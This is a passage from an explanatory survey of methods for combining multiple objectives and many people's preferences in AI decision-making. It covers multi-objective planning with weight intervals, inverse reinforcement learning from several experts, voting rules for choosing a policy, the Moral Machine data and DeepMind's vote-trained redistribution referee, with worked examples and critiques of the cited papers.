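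w₁ × distance + w₂ × risk

All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Moving this line towards lower totals until it last touches the achievable points finds the lowest total. This happens at a single corner unless the line is parallel to an edge of the front, in which case the edge's two corners and every point between them tie. Here the middle and cautious routes tie when distance has a weight of about one third.

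Each corner is best for a range of weights, so people can disagree about the weights and still want the same route. People who put 0.4 and 0.5 on distance both want the middle route, while a person who puts 0.2 on distance wants the cautious one. Averaging 0.2 with 0.5 gives 0.35, which still selects the middle route, so the cautious person has no effect on the result.

### A range of weights and a set of actions

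Weights are hard to determine even for one person. Chen and colleagues point out that different ways of asking produce different weights, and that preferences change over time. They therefore give each objective's weight as an interval. In the rescue example, the weight on distance is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the weight on risk between 0.5 and 0.9. The two must add up to 1, so the weight on distance can only be between 0.2 and 0.5. The best route is the cautious one at 0.2 and the middle one at 0.5, so distance ranges from 6.66 to 8.89 and risk from 0 to 1.12.

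The synthesis produces a "multi-strategy", which lists one or more allowed actions for each state. It is sound if every policy that uses only the allowed actions has an expected cost within the range for every objective. Chen and colleagues look for the most permissive sound multi-strategy, which forbids as few actions as possible. In the rescue example, it allows two policies, the middle route and the cautious route.

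They find it with a mixed-integer linear program. A variable η(s,a) is 1 if the robot may take action a in state s, and 0 if not. For each objective i and state s, μ and ν stand for the lowest and highest expected cost from that state onwards under the allowed actions. The program minimises

c · Σ (1 − η(s,a)) + Σ (ν_i(s₀) − μ_i(s₀))

Here s₀ is the starting state and c is a large constant, so the first term, the number of forbidden actions, dominates. The second term breaks ties in favour of narrower ranges. The main constraints are:

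- μ_i(s) ≤ r_i(s,a) + Σ δ(s,a)(t) · μ_i(t) + c · (1 − η(s,a))
- ν_i(s) ≥ r_i(s,a) + Σ δ(s,a)(t) · ν_i(t) − c · (1 − η(s,a))
- μ_i(s₀) is at least the lower limit for objective i, and ν_i(s₀) at most the upper limit

The cost of taking action a in state s is r_i(s,a), and δ(s,a)(t) is the probability of moving to state t. The last term is zero for an allowed action, so the constraint applies, while for a forbidden action the constant c makes the constraint so loose that it has no effect. Other constraints require at least one allowed action in every state the robot can reach. The rescue example needs 15 yes-or-no variables and takes less than a second to solve.

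### Checking several objectives at once

A model checker can verify the multi-strategy without relying on the optimiser. It deletes the forbidden actions and, for each objective, computes the smallest and largest expected cost over the remaining choices. If all these values are within the limits, the multi-strategy is sound. This also holds for a robot that switches between allowed actions during the trip or picks among them at random, because no way of choosing can have a lower expected cost than the best fixed policy or a higher one than the worst.

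Multi-objective model checking can also determine whether any policy meets several limits at once. Suppose the limits are 8 blocks and 0.5 fire zones. Neither route in the table meets both, but taking the middle route 42 per cent of the time and the cautious one otherwise averages 7.95 blocks and 0.47 fire zones. If the distance limit is 7.5, no policy meets both limits, and a single optimisation is enough to prove this. With weights of one third on distance and two thirds on risk, the lowest weighted total of any policy is about 2.96, whereas a policy within both limits would have a total of at most 2.83. Chen and colleagues use the model checker PRISM to compute their Pareto-optimal points by optimising weighted sums in this way.

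### What soundness leaves out

Soundness limits each objective separately, so a route with 8.89 blocks and 1.12 fire zones would be within both ranges, even though the middle route is shorter and no riskier. Nobody would choose the longer route, whatever their weights, but the optimiser's objective favours allowing it because the objective is to forbid as little as possible.

If the interval represents several people, soundness guarantees only that each cost stays between the values that people in the range would choose, so some of them may not get the policy they want. For example, the robot may take the middle route even though one of them would not accept any fire zones.

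Chen and colleagues suggest that a robot whose way is blocked by spreading fire can switch to another allowed action and keep the guarantee. That holds for an ordinary blocked road, but a spreading fire also changes how many fire zones each route passes through, and the proof does not cover the new map.

The paper has a theorem that the optimisation finds a sound and optimally permissive multi-strategy. The proof of soundness goes through, but "optimally permissive" has two problems. The first is that the algorithm computes the range for each objective only from the extreme weights. With two objectives this is enough, because each cost moves steadily in one direction as the weight shifts. With three it can fail, as these invented costs show:

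| Route | Time | Danger | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Safe | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose noise has a weight of 0.2, and time and danger have weights between 0.2 and 0.6. The fast route is best at one extreme and the safe route at the other, each with the lowest total, 2. Neither makes noise, so the algorithm sets the noise range to 0. But this limit excludes the balanced route, which a person who weights time and danger equally prefers because it totals 3.4 against 4 for the others. The result is still sound because the computed range can be too narrow but never too wide, but it doesn't accommodate people whose weights fall near the middle.

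The second problem is that the definition of permissiveness counts forbidden actions only in states the robot can reach, whereas the program also counts them in unreachable states. The proof treats the two totals as equal, but they differ when some state is unreachable.

### Model sizes and a test with a hundred people

Chen and colleagues tried the method on models of a surveillance drone with a human operator who gets tired, a scheduler that assigns tasks to processors, and a team of sensing agents. They solved each with a narrow and a wide range of weights. These are the largest models of each kind, with the smaller team model for comparison:

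| Model | States | Solving time (narrow, wide) | States with more than one allowed action (narrow, wide) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 113,901 | 15.3 s, 43.8 s | 1, 5,996 |
| Scheduler | 57,086 | 132.5 s, 14.6 s | 7,939, 23,605 |
| Team, smaller | 1,847 | 1.9 s, 2.3 s | 146, 189 |
| Team, larger | 12,475 | over an hour, over an hour | no result |

The paper's introduction reports models with more than a million states, but the largest in the results has 113,901. The number of states also doesn't reliably predict difficulty, since the solver failed on a team model with a ninth as many states as the drone model, which it solved. Wider ranges gave the controller more freedom in every model the solver solved.

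For the user study, Chen and colleagues recruited 100 participants on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each saw a grid map on which a robot had to travel a short distance, avoid risk and collect packages. The researchers asked for each person's priorities in four ways: percentages, ratings, comparisons between pairs of objectives, and comparisons between pairs of routes. They used the spread of the four answers as that person's interval. The participants then judged plans for three maps.

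In the first comparison, participants saw a plan based on their priorities next to an arbitrary plan that did not fit those priorities, without knowing which was which. They chose the plan based on their priorities 63 per cent of the time, and rated it as more accurate and more satisfying. In the second, they saw a single route next to a multi-strategy that marked where the robot had a choice. They found the multi-strategy more informative 71 per cent of the time and more satisfying 56 per cent of the time, but preferred it only about half the time.

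The 56 per cent figure is weak evidence. The result was barely significant, and the test treated the 300 answers as independent although each person gave three. An arbitrary plan is also a weak baseline, yet people chose it more than a third of the time. The study did not compare plans based on an interval with plans based on one simple question about weights, so it does not show whether modelling the uncertainty helped anybody.

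### Learning the objectives from several experts

The rescue robot's designer could write down distance and risk as numbers, but social norms are harder to specify. In *MORAL* (Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning), Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) infer a reward from each of several experts and then ask a person how to combine these rewards.

The first stage uses adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. For each expert, a neural network learns to distinguish the expert's moves from the agent's, while the agent learns to make moves that the network classifies as the expert's. After training, the network's score for how closely a move resembles the expert's becomes that expert's reward function.

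In the second stage, the agent trains on a weighted sum of these rewards, to which the designer can add a mission reward. Nobody knows the weights at first, so all non-negative weights up to a fixed size are equally likely. At intervals a person sees two of the agent's recent runs and picks the better one. The model for the answer is

P(run 1 preferred | w) = exp(w·r₁) / (exp(w·r₁) + exp(w·r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ list the rewards each run earned. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards weights that fit the answer, and the agent trains on the average weights until the next question. To save the person's time, the program picks a pair of runs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

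For example, suppose the weight is either all on helping people or all on cleaning, with equal probability. Run 1 scores 2 on helping and 0 on cleaning, and run 2 scores 0 on helping and 1 on cleaning. If the person picks run 1, the probability that all the weight is on helping rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If every score were ten times larger, the same choice would raise it to 0.99995, so one careless answer would almost settle the estimate. Peschl and colleagues therefore rescale each inferred reward by the total reward that the agent imitating that expert earns.

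The questions replace a fixed ethical weight, which is difficult for the designer to choose when the rewards are inferred. In *Aligning AI with Human Norms*, the master's thesis behind the paper, Peschl (2021) first tried fixed weights. With a weight of about 0.2 on the mission and the rest on the inferred reward, the agent rescued everybody and used its remaining time on the mission. At 0.15 or below it spent much less time on the mission, and at 0.25 or above it left people behind. The scale of an inferred reward also changes with the set of demonstrations, so a weight that works for one set may be useless for another.

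### A burning warehouse and a delivery round

The thesis calls the first test environment Burning Warehouse, and the paper calls it Emergency. Six lost workers stand on a 6-by-6 grid with a fire extinguisher in one corner. The mission reward counts only how many of the 75 steps the agent spends at the extinguisher. The norm of rescuing people comes from 50 demonstrations. In the comparisons, the run with more people rescued wins, and time at the extinguisher breaks ties.

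Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with an earlier method, deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which learns one reward from comparisons alone:

| Method | Comparisons | People rescued (of 6) | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

With only ten comparisons, MORAL rescued everybody and spent less time at the extinguisher. But it had an advantage because it also received the demonstrations and the mission reward, so Peschl warns in the thesis that comparing the two methods needs care. Peschl expects the older method to do better on norms that are complex over time, given enough comparisons.

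In the Delivery environment, making deliveries, helping people and cleaning conflict because the agent has only 50 steps. The 16 by 16 grid has 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases that break if the agent steps on them. One expert demonstrates helping and the other cleaning, and both avoid the vases. The person answering the questions has a target ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning, and prefers the run that comes closer to it.

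With 25 comparisons per ratio, MORAL found policies close to most of the targets. For a target of 1:2:3 for help, deliveries and cleaning, the agent helped about three people, made about five deliveries and cleaned about seven tiles. Vases broke more often when deliveries had more weight, because the mission reward ignores vases. Using 50 randomly chosen comparisons gave worse results than using 25 carefully chosen ones. Peschl and colleagues also replaced some answers with random ones. Errors rose sharply when one answer in ten was random and more slowly after that. Even with three random answers in ten, carefully chosen comparisons did slightly better than randomly chosen ones with perfect answers.

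In all of these results, reinforcement learning agents produced the demonstrations and a formula answered the questions. People would be less consistent, and random noise only roughly approximates their mistakes.

### When the experts agree on what to avoid

In another test, the answers always favoured the run that broke more vases, but the agent, trained only on the two inferred rewards, still broke fewer and fewer of them. Both experts avoided vases and the weights cannot be negative, so no answer could make breaking vases a goal.

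Peschl and colleagues prove that if every reward comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the optimal policy is the one with the smallest weighted average distance from the experts' behaviour. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For safety, the thesis also proves that if every expert is sufficiently unlikely to produce certain runs, the combined policy is also unlikely to produce them, whatever the weights.

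"Sufficiently" is important here, because the probability that counts as low enough depends on how much the experts disagree. Suppose there are three possible runs and no chance events:

| Run | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Combined policy, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 98.99% | 0.01% | 33.3% |
| Clean tiles | 0.01% | 98.99% | 33.3% |
| Smash vases | 1% | 1% | 33.4% |

The combined policy takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Each expert almost never does the other's task, so helping and cleaning both get a low mean. Smashing vases, which each expert does once in a hundred runs, becomes the most likely outcome. The theorem still holds, but experts who disagree this much would have to smash vases far less than once in a hundred runs for the theorem to help. Peschl describes the theorem as an approximate justification rather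 than a formal criterion for every environment. It also no longer applies directly once the designer adds a mission reward that ignores vases.

Like Rodríguez Soto's guarantee, the theorems cover optimal policies but not trained ones. They also don't specify who should answer the questions. MORAL learns from several experts' demonstrations, but one person sets the priorities. If two people with opposite priorities took turns answering, the model would treat their disagreement as noise in one person's answers and would probably arrive at weights in between, which neither wanted.

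### Settling dilemmas for each user

When each agent serves one user, it can follow that user's priorities without merging them with other users'. Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023), in *Learning to Identify and Settle Dilemmas Through Contextual User Preferences*, simulate a smart grid in which each agent manages one building's energy. The agents receive separate rewards for moral values such as affordability and environmental sustainability. Users set a threshold for each value, and an agent faces a dilemma if none of the actions it knows meets all the thresholds. It then asks its user to choose, and reuses the answer in similar situations.

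Suppose a user requires at least 0.7 on both affordability and sustainability. Buying from the national grid scores 0.9 on affordability and 0.3 on sustainability, while saving energy with the heating off scores 0.5 and 0.9. Neither option meets both thresholds, so the agent asks the user. It would not ask a user who requires only 0.3 on each, so the thresholds determine how much of the decision the user makes. The definition of a "similar" situation matters just as much, because the agent could otherwise reuse an answer given on a mild evening and turn off the heating in a frost.

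This method was tested in a simulation and has no guarantee like that of Chen and colleagues. If an agent wrongly estimates how well its actions serve each value, it can miss a dilemma or report one that does not exist.

### The value systems of a society

Learning each user's priorities separately takes many answers, and people often fall into groups with similar priorities. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns these groups from people's choices. Given a list of value names, the method learns a "grounding" for each value, a function shared by the whole society that measures how well an option serves that value. It also learns a small set of value systems, each describing how one group ranks or weighs the values.

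People can agree about what each option is like and still choose differently because their priorities differ. In a travel example with invented numbers, everyone might agree that a train scores 0.9 for sustainability and 0.4 for speed, and that a car scores 0.3 and 0.8. A group that puts 0.8 of its weight on speed and 0.2 on sustainability prefers the car, by 0.70 to 0.50. A group with those weights reversed prefers the train, by 0.80 to 0.40.

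Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that a shared grounding may not exist, for instance in a multicultural society. If two communities mean different things by "fairness", a method that assumes one meaning may record their disagreement as a difference in priorities. The researchers also describe their method as heuristic, so it cannot guarantee the best grouping, and they found it difficult to keep the number of groups small and to interpret the learned groundings.

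In the travel case studied by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the groups matched both people's stated preferences and the purpose of their trips, such as shopping or business. This makes the groups plausible but harder to interpret. A person who takes a taxi to a meeting and a bus to the shops may have the same values on both trips but be in more of a hurry on one. The researchers suggest that future work separate the goal of a task from the values behind it.

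They also proposed extending the method to sequences of decisions, such as those the rescue robot and the delivery agent face. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) does this. Several value systems suit a route planner, which can serve each group differently, but a robot on a shared street can follow only one policy at a time, even when its neighbours belong to different groups.

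## Choosing one policy for a population by voting rules

When one policy has to serve people with different priorities, the most obvious rule is to add up everyone's rewards and pick the policy with the highest total.

### Why adding up rewards is unsafe

Suppose one person values policy A at 10 and policy B at 0, and two other people value A at 0 and B at 4.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
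| First person | 10 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 4 |
| Third person | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |
| Total if the first person's rewards are halved | 5 | 8 |

Halving the first person's scale changes the winner, even though nobody's ranking changes. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) call this a major shortcoming because nobody can observe a person's scale. A program that infers rewards from behaviour cannot distinguish rewards of 10 and 0 from rewards of 5 and 0, since both lead to the same choices.

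The designer could rescale each person's rewards so that their best policy scores 1 and their worst 0. Policy B then wins by 2 to 1. But this assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. If the first person needs policy A to receive dialysis supplies and the others merely dislike the noise, the original figures may have been more accurate. A method that uses only rankings also loses information about how much each policy matters to each person. Alamdari and colleagues accept that loss because economists and moral philosophers have long doubted that people's utilities share a common scale.

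### A majority that goes round in a circle

Rankings have their own difficulty. Suppose a medical drone makes one flight each morning to one of three villages of equal size, and each village cares only about its own share of the flights. The villages consider three timetables:

| Timetable | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Q | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| R | 40% | 0% | 60% |

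Villages 2 and 3 prefer Q to P, villages 1 and 3 prefer R to Q, and villages 1 and 2 prefer P to R. Two thirds of the people therefore want to replace any timetable that is in force. If they vote on P against Q and then on the winner against R, they end up with R, but a different order gives a different result. Other ways of dividing the flights do not solve this, because any two villages can gain by taking the third one's flights and sharing them.

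Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that the difficulty is general. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) restates his theorem for designers of reinforcement learning systems. With at least three options and two people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- An option never loses by rising in somebody's ranking.
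- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No collective order is ruled out in advance.
- No single person dictates the result.

Every rule therefore gives up at least one condition, and designers usually leave it unsaid which one they have chosen to give up.

### Volume as a substitute for rank

Voting rules need a list of options, and an MDP has far too many policies to list. With 243 states and six actions, there are about 10^189 deterministic policies and infinitely many stochastic ones.

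Alamdari and colleagues avoid the list by using occupancy measures. Each policy's occupancy measure is a point, and together these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. A person's utility is linear in the occupancy measure, so a flat cut through the polytope separates the policies that give them more than some amount from those that give them less. The share of the volume on the lower side replaces the rank:

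F_i(v) = volume of the policies that give person i at most v / volume of all policies

If F_i is 0.9 for some policy, person i likes that policy at least as much as they like 90 per cent of all policies. Doubling the person's rewards does not change F_i.

In the village example, the choice is the same every morning, so a policy is three shares of the flights, which add up to 1. The polytope is a triangle, and each corner is a policy that sends all the flights to one village. A village that gets a share s of the flights likes the policy at least as much as a fraction 1 − (1 − s)² of the policies in the triangle. That fraction is 0.56 for a third of the flights, 0.75 for half and 0.84 for 60 per cent.

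Four rules from voting theory carry over:

- Under α-approval, a person approves a policy if F_i is at least α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 1, people approve only their favourite policies, which is plurality voting.
- In an ordinary Borda count, a voter gives an option one point for each option ranked below it. The volume version adds up F_i over all the people.
- The proportional veto core gives x per cent of the people the power to veto x per cent of the policies. A group that makes up a fraction g of the population blocks a policy if its members all prefer a set of policies that fills more than 1 − g of the volume. The core contains every policy that no group blocks.
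- A policy is q-quantile fair if F_i is at least q for every person. The max-quantile rule looks for the highest possible q.

For the three villages, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Division of flights |
|---|---|
| Plurality | All flights to one village |
| Approval with α = 0.75 | Half each to two villages, none to the third |
| Borda count | One third each |
| Max-quantile | One third each |
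| Proportional veto core | Any division with at least 18% for each village and at most 58% for any |

Alamdari and colleagues prove that every MDP has a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 0.37, for any number of people with any preferences. The proof uses the polytope's centre of gravity, since any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. The policy at the centre does not depend on anyone's preferences, so it is only a fallback, and the max-quantile rule searches for a better policy.

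They also claim that the bound is tight, but their example, in which each person wants a different action, does not establish this. The villages also want different actions, and with three actions the bound is 4/9, but an equal division gives each village 5/9. The bound is tight if each person instead wants to avoid a different action. If the villages object to noise and want as few flights as possible, an equal division gives each exactly 4/9, and no other division gives all three more.

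Volume also depends on how the designer writes the model. Suppose there are two equally good routes to village 1, and the designer lists them as separate actions. A policy picked at random from the polytope now sends half its flights to village 1 on average, so a policy that sends only a third there ranks low for that village. The max-quantile rule then gives village 1 about 53 per cent of the flights and the others 23 per cent each, although nobody's preferences have changed. The rule violates Arrow's third condition, because how it ranks two policies depends on which others the model contains.

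### Guaranteed minimums, and the rules that are hard to compute

To find the best q, Alamdari and colleagues try a value, work out the utility v_i that each person needs to reach it, and ask whether any occupancy measure d satisfies

Σ d(s,a) · R_i(s,a) ≥ v_i, for every person i

The sum runs over all states and actions. Each line is a linear constraint, so the question can be solved efficiently as a linear program, and they raise or lower q depending on the result. The same program handles minimums that people choose for themselves. For example, it finds that some policy can guarantee each village 30 per cent of the flights, but none can guarantee 35 per cent.

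An outsider can check the finished policy by computing each person's expected utility and comparing it with the promised minimum, without having to trust the voting program. The minimum applies only to average utility, however. If the drone chooses its destination at random each morning, a village with 30 per cent of the flights will get none in about one fortnight in 150.

Many policies may satisfy the minimums, and Alamdari and colleagues pick the one with the highest total utility. This policy is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better for somebody and worse for nobody would also meet the minimums and have a higher total. But this step adds up rewards again, so the designer has to rescale them first to avoid the original problem.

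The algorithm for the proportional veto core also sets a minimum for each person. Each person in turn removes the part of the polytope they like least, up to slightly less than 1/n of the whole. In the village example, the first village secures 18 per cent of the flights, the second 24 per cent, and the third is left with about 58 per cent. No group can block this division, but it depends on who goes first, so the designer would have to draw lots or look for a more central policy.

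Plurality is the simplest rule to state but the hardest to compute. Suppose the policy must settle a dispute between two people in each state, and a person approves only a policy that decides all their disputes in their favour. Finding the most popular policy then means finding the largest group of people with no disputes among themselves, which is NP-hard even to approximate well. Approval voting is also NP-hard when α is above 7/8, but it is easy when α is below 1/e, because some policy then has everybody's approval. The complexity of the Borda count is an open question. In practice, Alamdari and colleagues solve approval voting with a mixed-integer program that needs only one binary variable per person.

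### Five warehouses and ten people

To compare the rules, Alamdari and colleagues simulated an inspector who watches five warehouses and can visit one at a time. An unvisited warehouse drifts from normal to risky to an incident, and a visit returns it to normal. Each person cares about certain warehouses and loses between 100 and 250 points, times a personal scale factor, when one of them has an incident without a visit. One version has five people who each care about a different warehouse, and the other has ten people who care about random sets of warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning equal outcomes. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of people's utilities, so higher is better. Both use utilities rescaled from 0 to 1.

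| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

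The max-quantile rule gave the most equal outcomes, and the Borda count came close even though it was not designed for fairness. Plurality led to a policy that served one person almost exclusively.

The comparison puts the first two rules at a disadvantage because they used the raw personal scale factors, while the scores did not depend on them. These factors ranged from 0.25 to the number of people, so with ten people one person's losses could count 40 times as much as another's. The experiment therefore confirms that adding up rewards goes wrong when the scales are arbitrary, but it does not test the obvious alternative of rescaling everyone's rewards before adding them up.

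Applying each rule took less than ten minutes, but estimating the volumes from 500,000 random policies took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes. Alamdari and colleagues say that the approach needs better algorithms to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions, and they leave unknown environments to future work. People might also misreport their preferences to get a better result. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that no reasonable voting rule is immune to this, and Alamdari and colleagues expect the same to hold for policies. They argue that cheating would be difficult if the program inferred rewards from behaviour, because a person would have to work out which misleading actions would shift the final policy in their favour.

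### Voting on whom a car should spare

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, apply voting to single decisions instead of whole policies. They used answers to the Moral Machine survey, in which 1,303,778 people made 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes of a crash. Their system has four steps:

1. It collects each voter's choices, about 14 per person.
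2. It learns a model of each voter. An outcome x is a list of 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are children, doctors or dogs. The model gives each feature a weight, and the probability that the voter prefers x to z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where β is the list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. It averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters into one summary model, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult them all.
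4. In a dilemma, it picks the available outcome with the highest score under the summary model.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under the summary model, this outcome is a winner by almost any sensible voting rule, including plurality and Borda. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose a rule, but only because averaging has already removed the disagreement. If the three villages were the voters, each timetable would have the same average score, so the cycle would be lost before anyone applied a voting rule.

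Averaging weights also amounts to adding up rewards. Suppose one voter's model scores outcome A 10 points above B, and two others score B 4 points above A. Each model predicts its voter's choice with near certainty, since even Φ(4) is 0.99997. A vote among them picks B, but the average favours A. The size of a voter's weights may be a poor measure of how strongly they feel. With about 14 answers and 23 features, some weights can usually fit every answer, and scaling them up then always improves the fit slightly, so the result can depend on when the fitting program stops.

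Such reversals seem to be rare in the actual data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the summary model chose the same outcome as a Borda count over the individual voter models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two outcomes and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. These figures measure only agreement with the learned voter models, not whether those models match the voters or whether the choices are right.

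Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 answers may be too few. In a simulation with 20 voters whose true weights they knew, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. In a related project for a Pittsburgh food charity, a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90 per cent of their choices. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) lists kidney exchanges and assistance to judges among possible uses.

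### A redistribution policy trained to win votes

In the systems so far, people's preferences are inputs to a calculation. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained a policy to share out money in an investment game, then asked people whether they preferred it to other schemes.

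Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One, the "head", gets 10 coins, and the three "tail" players get equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Everyone decides how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent before a referee distributes it. If the referee divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player is tempted to let the others contribute.

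Suppose the head contributes 5 of 10 coins and each tail player contributes both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins, and three standard schemes divide it as follows:

| Scheme | Basis | Head receives | Each tail player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

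Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate players, using data from about 4,000 pilot participants. The simulated players tended to vote for the scheme that paid them more relative to the coins they had started with. A second network, the referee, then learned by reinforcement learning to win as many of their votes as possible. It trained against the liberal egalitarian scheme, which had won a tournament among the standard schemes and mixtures of them. The tournament produced no majority cycles.

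New groups of people then played under the trained referee and one rival, and voted for the one they preferred:

| Rival | Votes for the trained referee | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Referee trained on simulated self-interested players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

It also won 63 per cent of the votes against human referees, who were former players given up to an hour of training and paid £2 per vote.

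The trained referee has no memory of earlier rounds, so Koster and colleagues could plot its whole policy as a surface. Like the liberal egalitarian scheme, it pays people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contribute, but it gives almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. It beat every rival overall, but its margin over the liberal egalitarian scheme was narrow. With the most unequal starting amounts, it got 47 per cent of the vote against that scheme, which is not reliably different from a tie.

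A policy that favors the majority too directly can leave it worse off. The referee trained on self-interested players gave most of the money to the three tail players. The head player, who was the richest, soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the tail players were worse off too. People voted mainly for the referee they thought would pay them best, but the tail players' earnings also depended on the head player's contributions.

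Koster and colleagues chose the referee for the last rounds by lottery rather than by majority. Each referee's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's votes, so a single dissenter among four players still had a one in four chance of getting the referee they wanted. Players therefore had no reason to vote dishonestly. The lottery was used to elicit preferences, but the referee was trained to maximise the number of votes, and a designer who deployed such a system would have to choose between a lottery and maximising votes.

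Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, discuss this work alongside studies in which the designer chooses the goal, such as one where a simulated tax planner maximises the product of productivity and equality. Training on votes means the designer does not have to choose such a formula. They also warn that the quality of simulation results depends on how realistic the simulated people are, which is a reason to test such policies on real voters, as Koster and colleagues did.

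### Voting rules hidden in preference training

Some systems apply a voting rule that nobody deliberately chose. Developers often train language models by asking people to compare answers, fitting one score to each answer, and rewarding the model for high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this method can amount to something like a Borda count.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, A averages 1.2 points per person and B averages 1.4. Scores fitted to people's pairwise comparisons also put B first if every pair is compared equally often. B is defensible as a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but developers who use these scores should know that they are choosing it over the majority's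 favourite.

The survey lists methods that make the choice explicit. MaxMin training aims to do as well as possible for the group the model serves worst. Nash learning and maximal lotteries are methods for finding a mixture of answers that no rival beats in more than half of the comparisons on average. For the timetables P, Q and R, the maximal lottery picks each with probability one third, which gives every village a third of the flights in expectation. According to the survey, some of the links between these methods and voting theory still rest on preprints.

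A designer can also group people before choosing one policy. The method Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published in 2026 returns a set of weights and a matching policy for each group in a society. They tested it on two artificial MDPs with simulated people. The groups could then vote, with each group's vote weighted by its size, but the paper does not include that step.

### Whether a majority's preference is an ethical standard

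Noothigattu and colleagues observe that ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on principles. They suggest that if nobody can specify the correct answer, a self-driving car can use society's opinion as an approximation. They also cite an argument by Vincent Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may be morally better than following any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

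Voting cancels out individual mistakes only if people make different ones. If each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a common prejudice lowers that chance to 40 per cent, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Voting therefore makes a shared bias worse. The Moral Machine's dilemmas varied the victims' gender, profession and fitness, and people are likely to share prejudices about these. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong to consider such features at all.

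*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that the survey was meant to describe people's preferences. Edmond Awad, one of the survey's creators, said so, yet he and colleagues also proposed using the data to automate decisions. Somebody who answers 13 puzzles on a website has not agreed that cars should follow the result. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change of purpose. They defend the vote as a last resort, for use only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. They also hope to add ethical principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever the principles leave open.

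A majority can also vote to harm a minority. If all three villages object to noise, villages 1 and 2 can vote to send every flight over village 3, and no later majority will reverse the decision. In the investment game, the head player had some protection because the others needed the money, but village 3 has nothing to withhold from the other villages.

Koster and colleagues raise this "tyranny of the majority" themselves. They reply that the problem is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged players were the majority, as they are in most real income distributions. For other uses, they note, without recommending it, that a designer could add constraints that protect particular groups, as laws do. They also say that people should decide whether to adopt any policy the method produces.

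Such a constraint could limit the flights over any one village to 40 per cent of the total. It would be linear, and anyone could check it. But the villages could not adopt the limit by the same majority vote, because villages 1 and 2 would vote against it. They would also vote against the max-quantile rule, which gives each village a third of the flights. The limit would have to come from a law or from an agreement the villages made before they knew where the drone would fly.

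## Language models trained on rules written by the public

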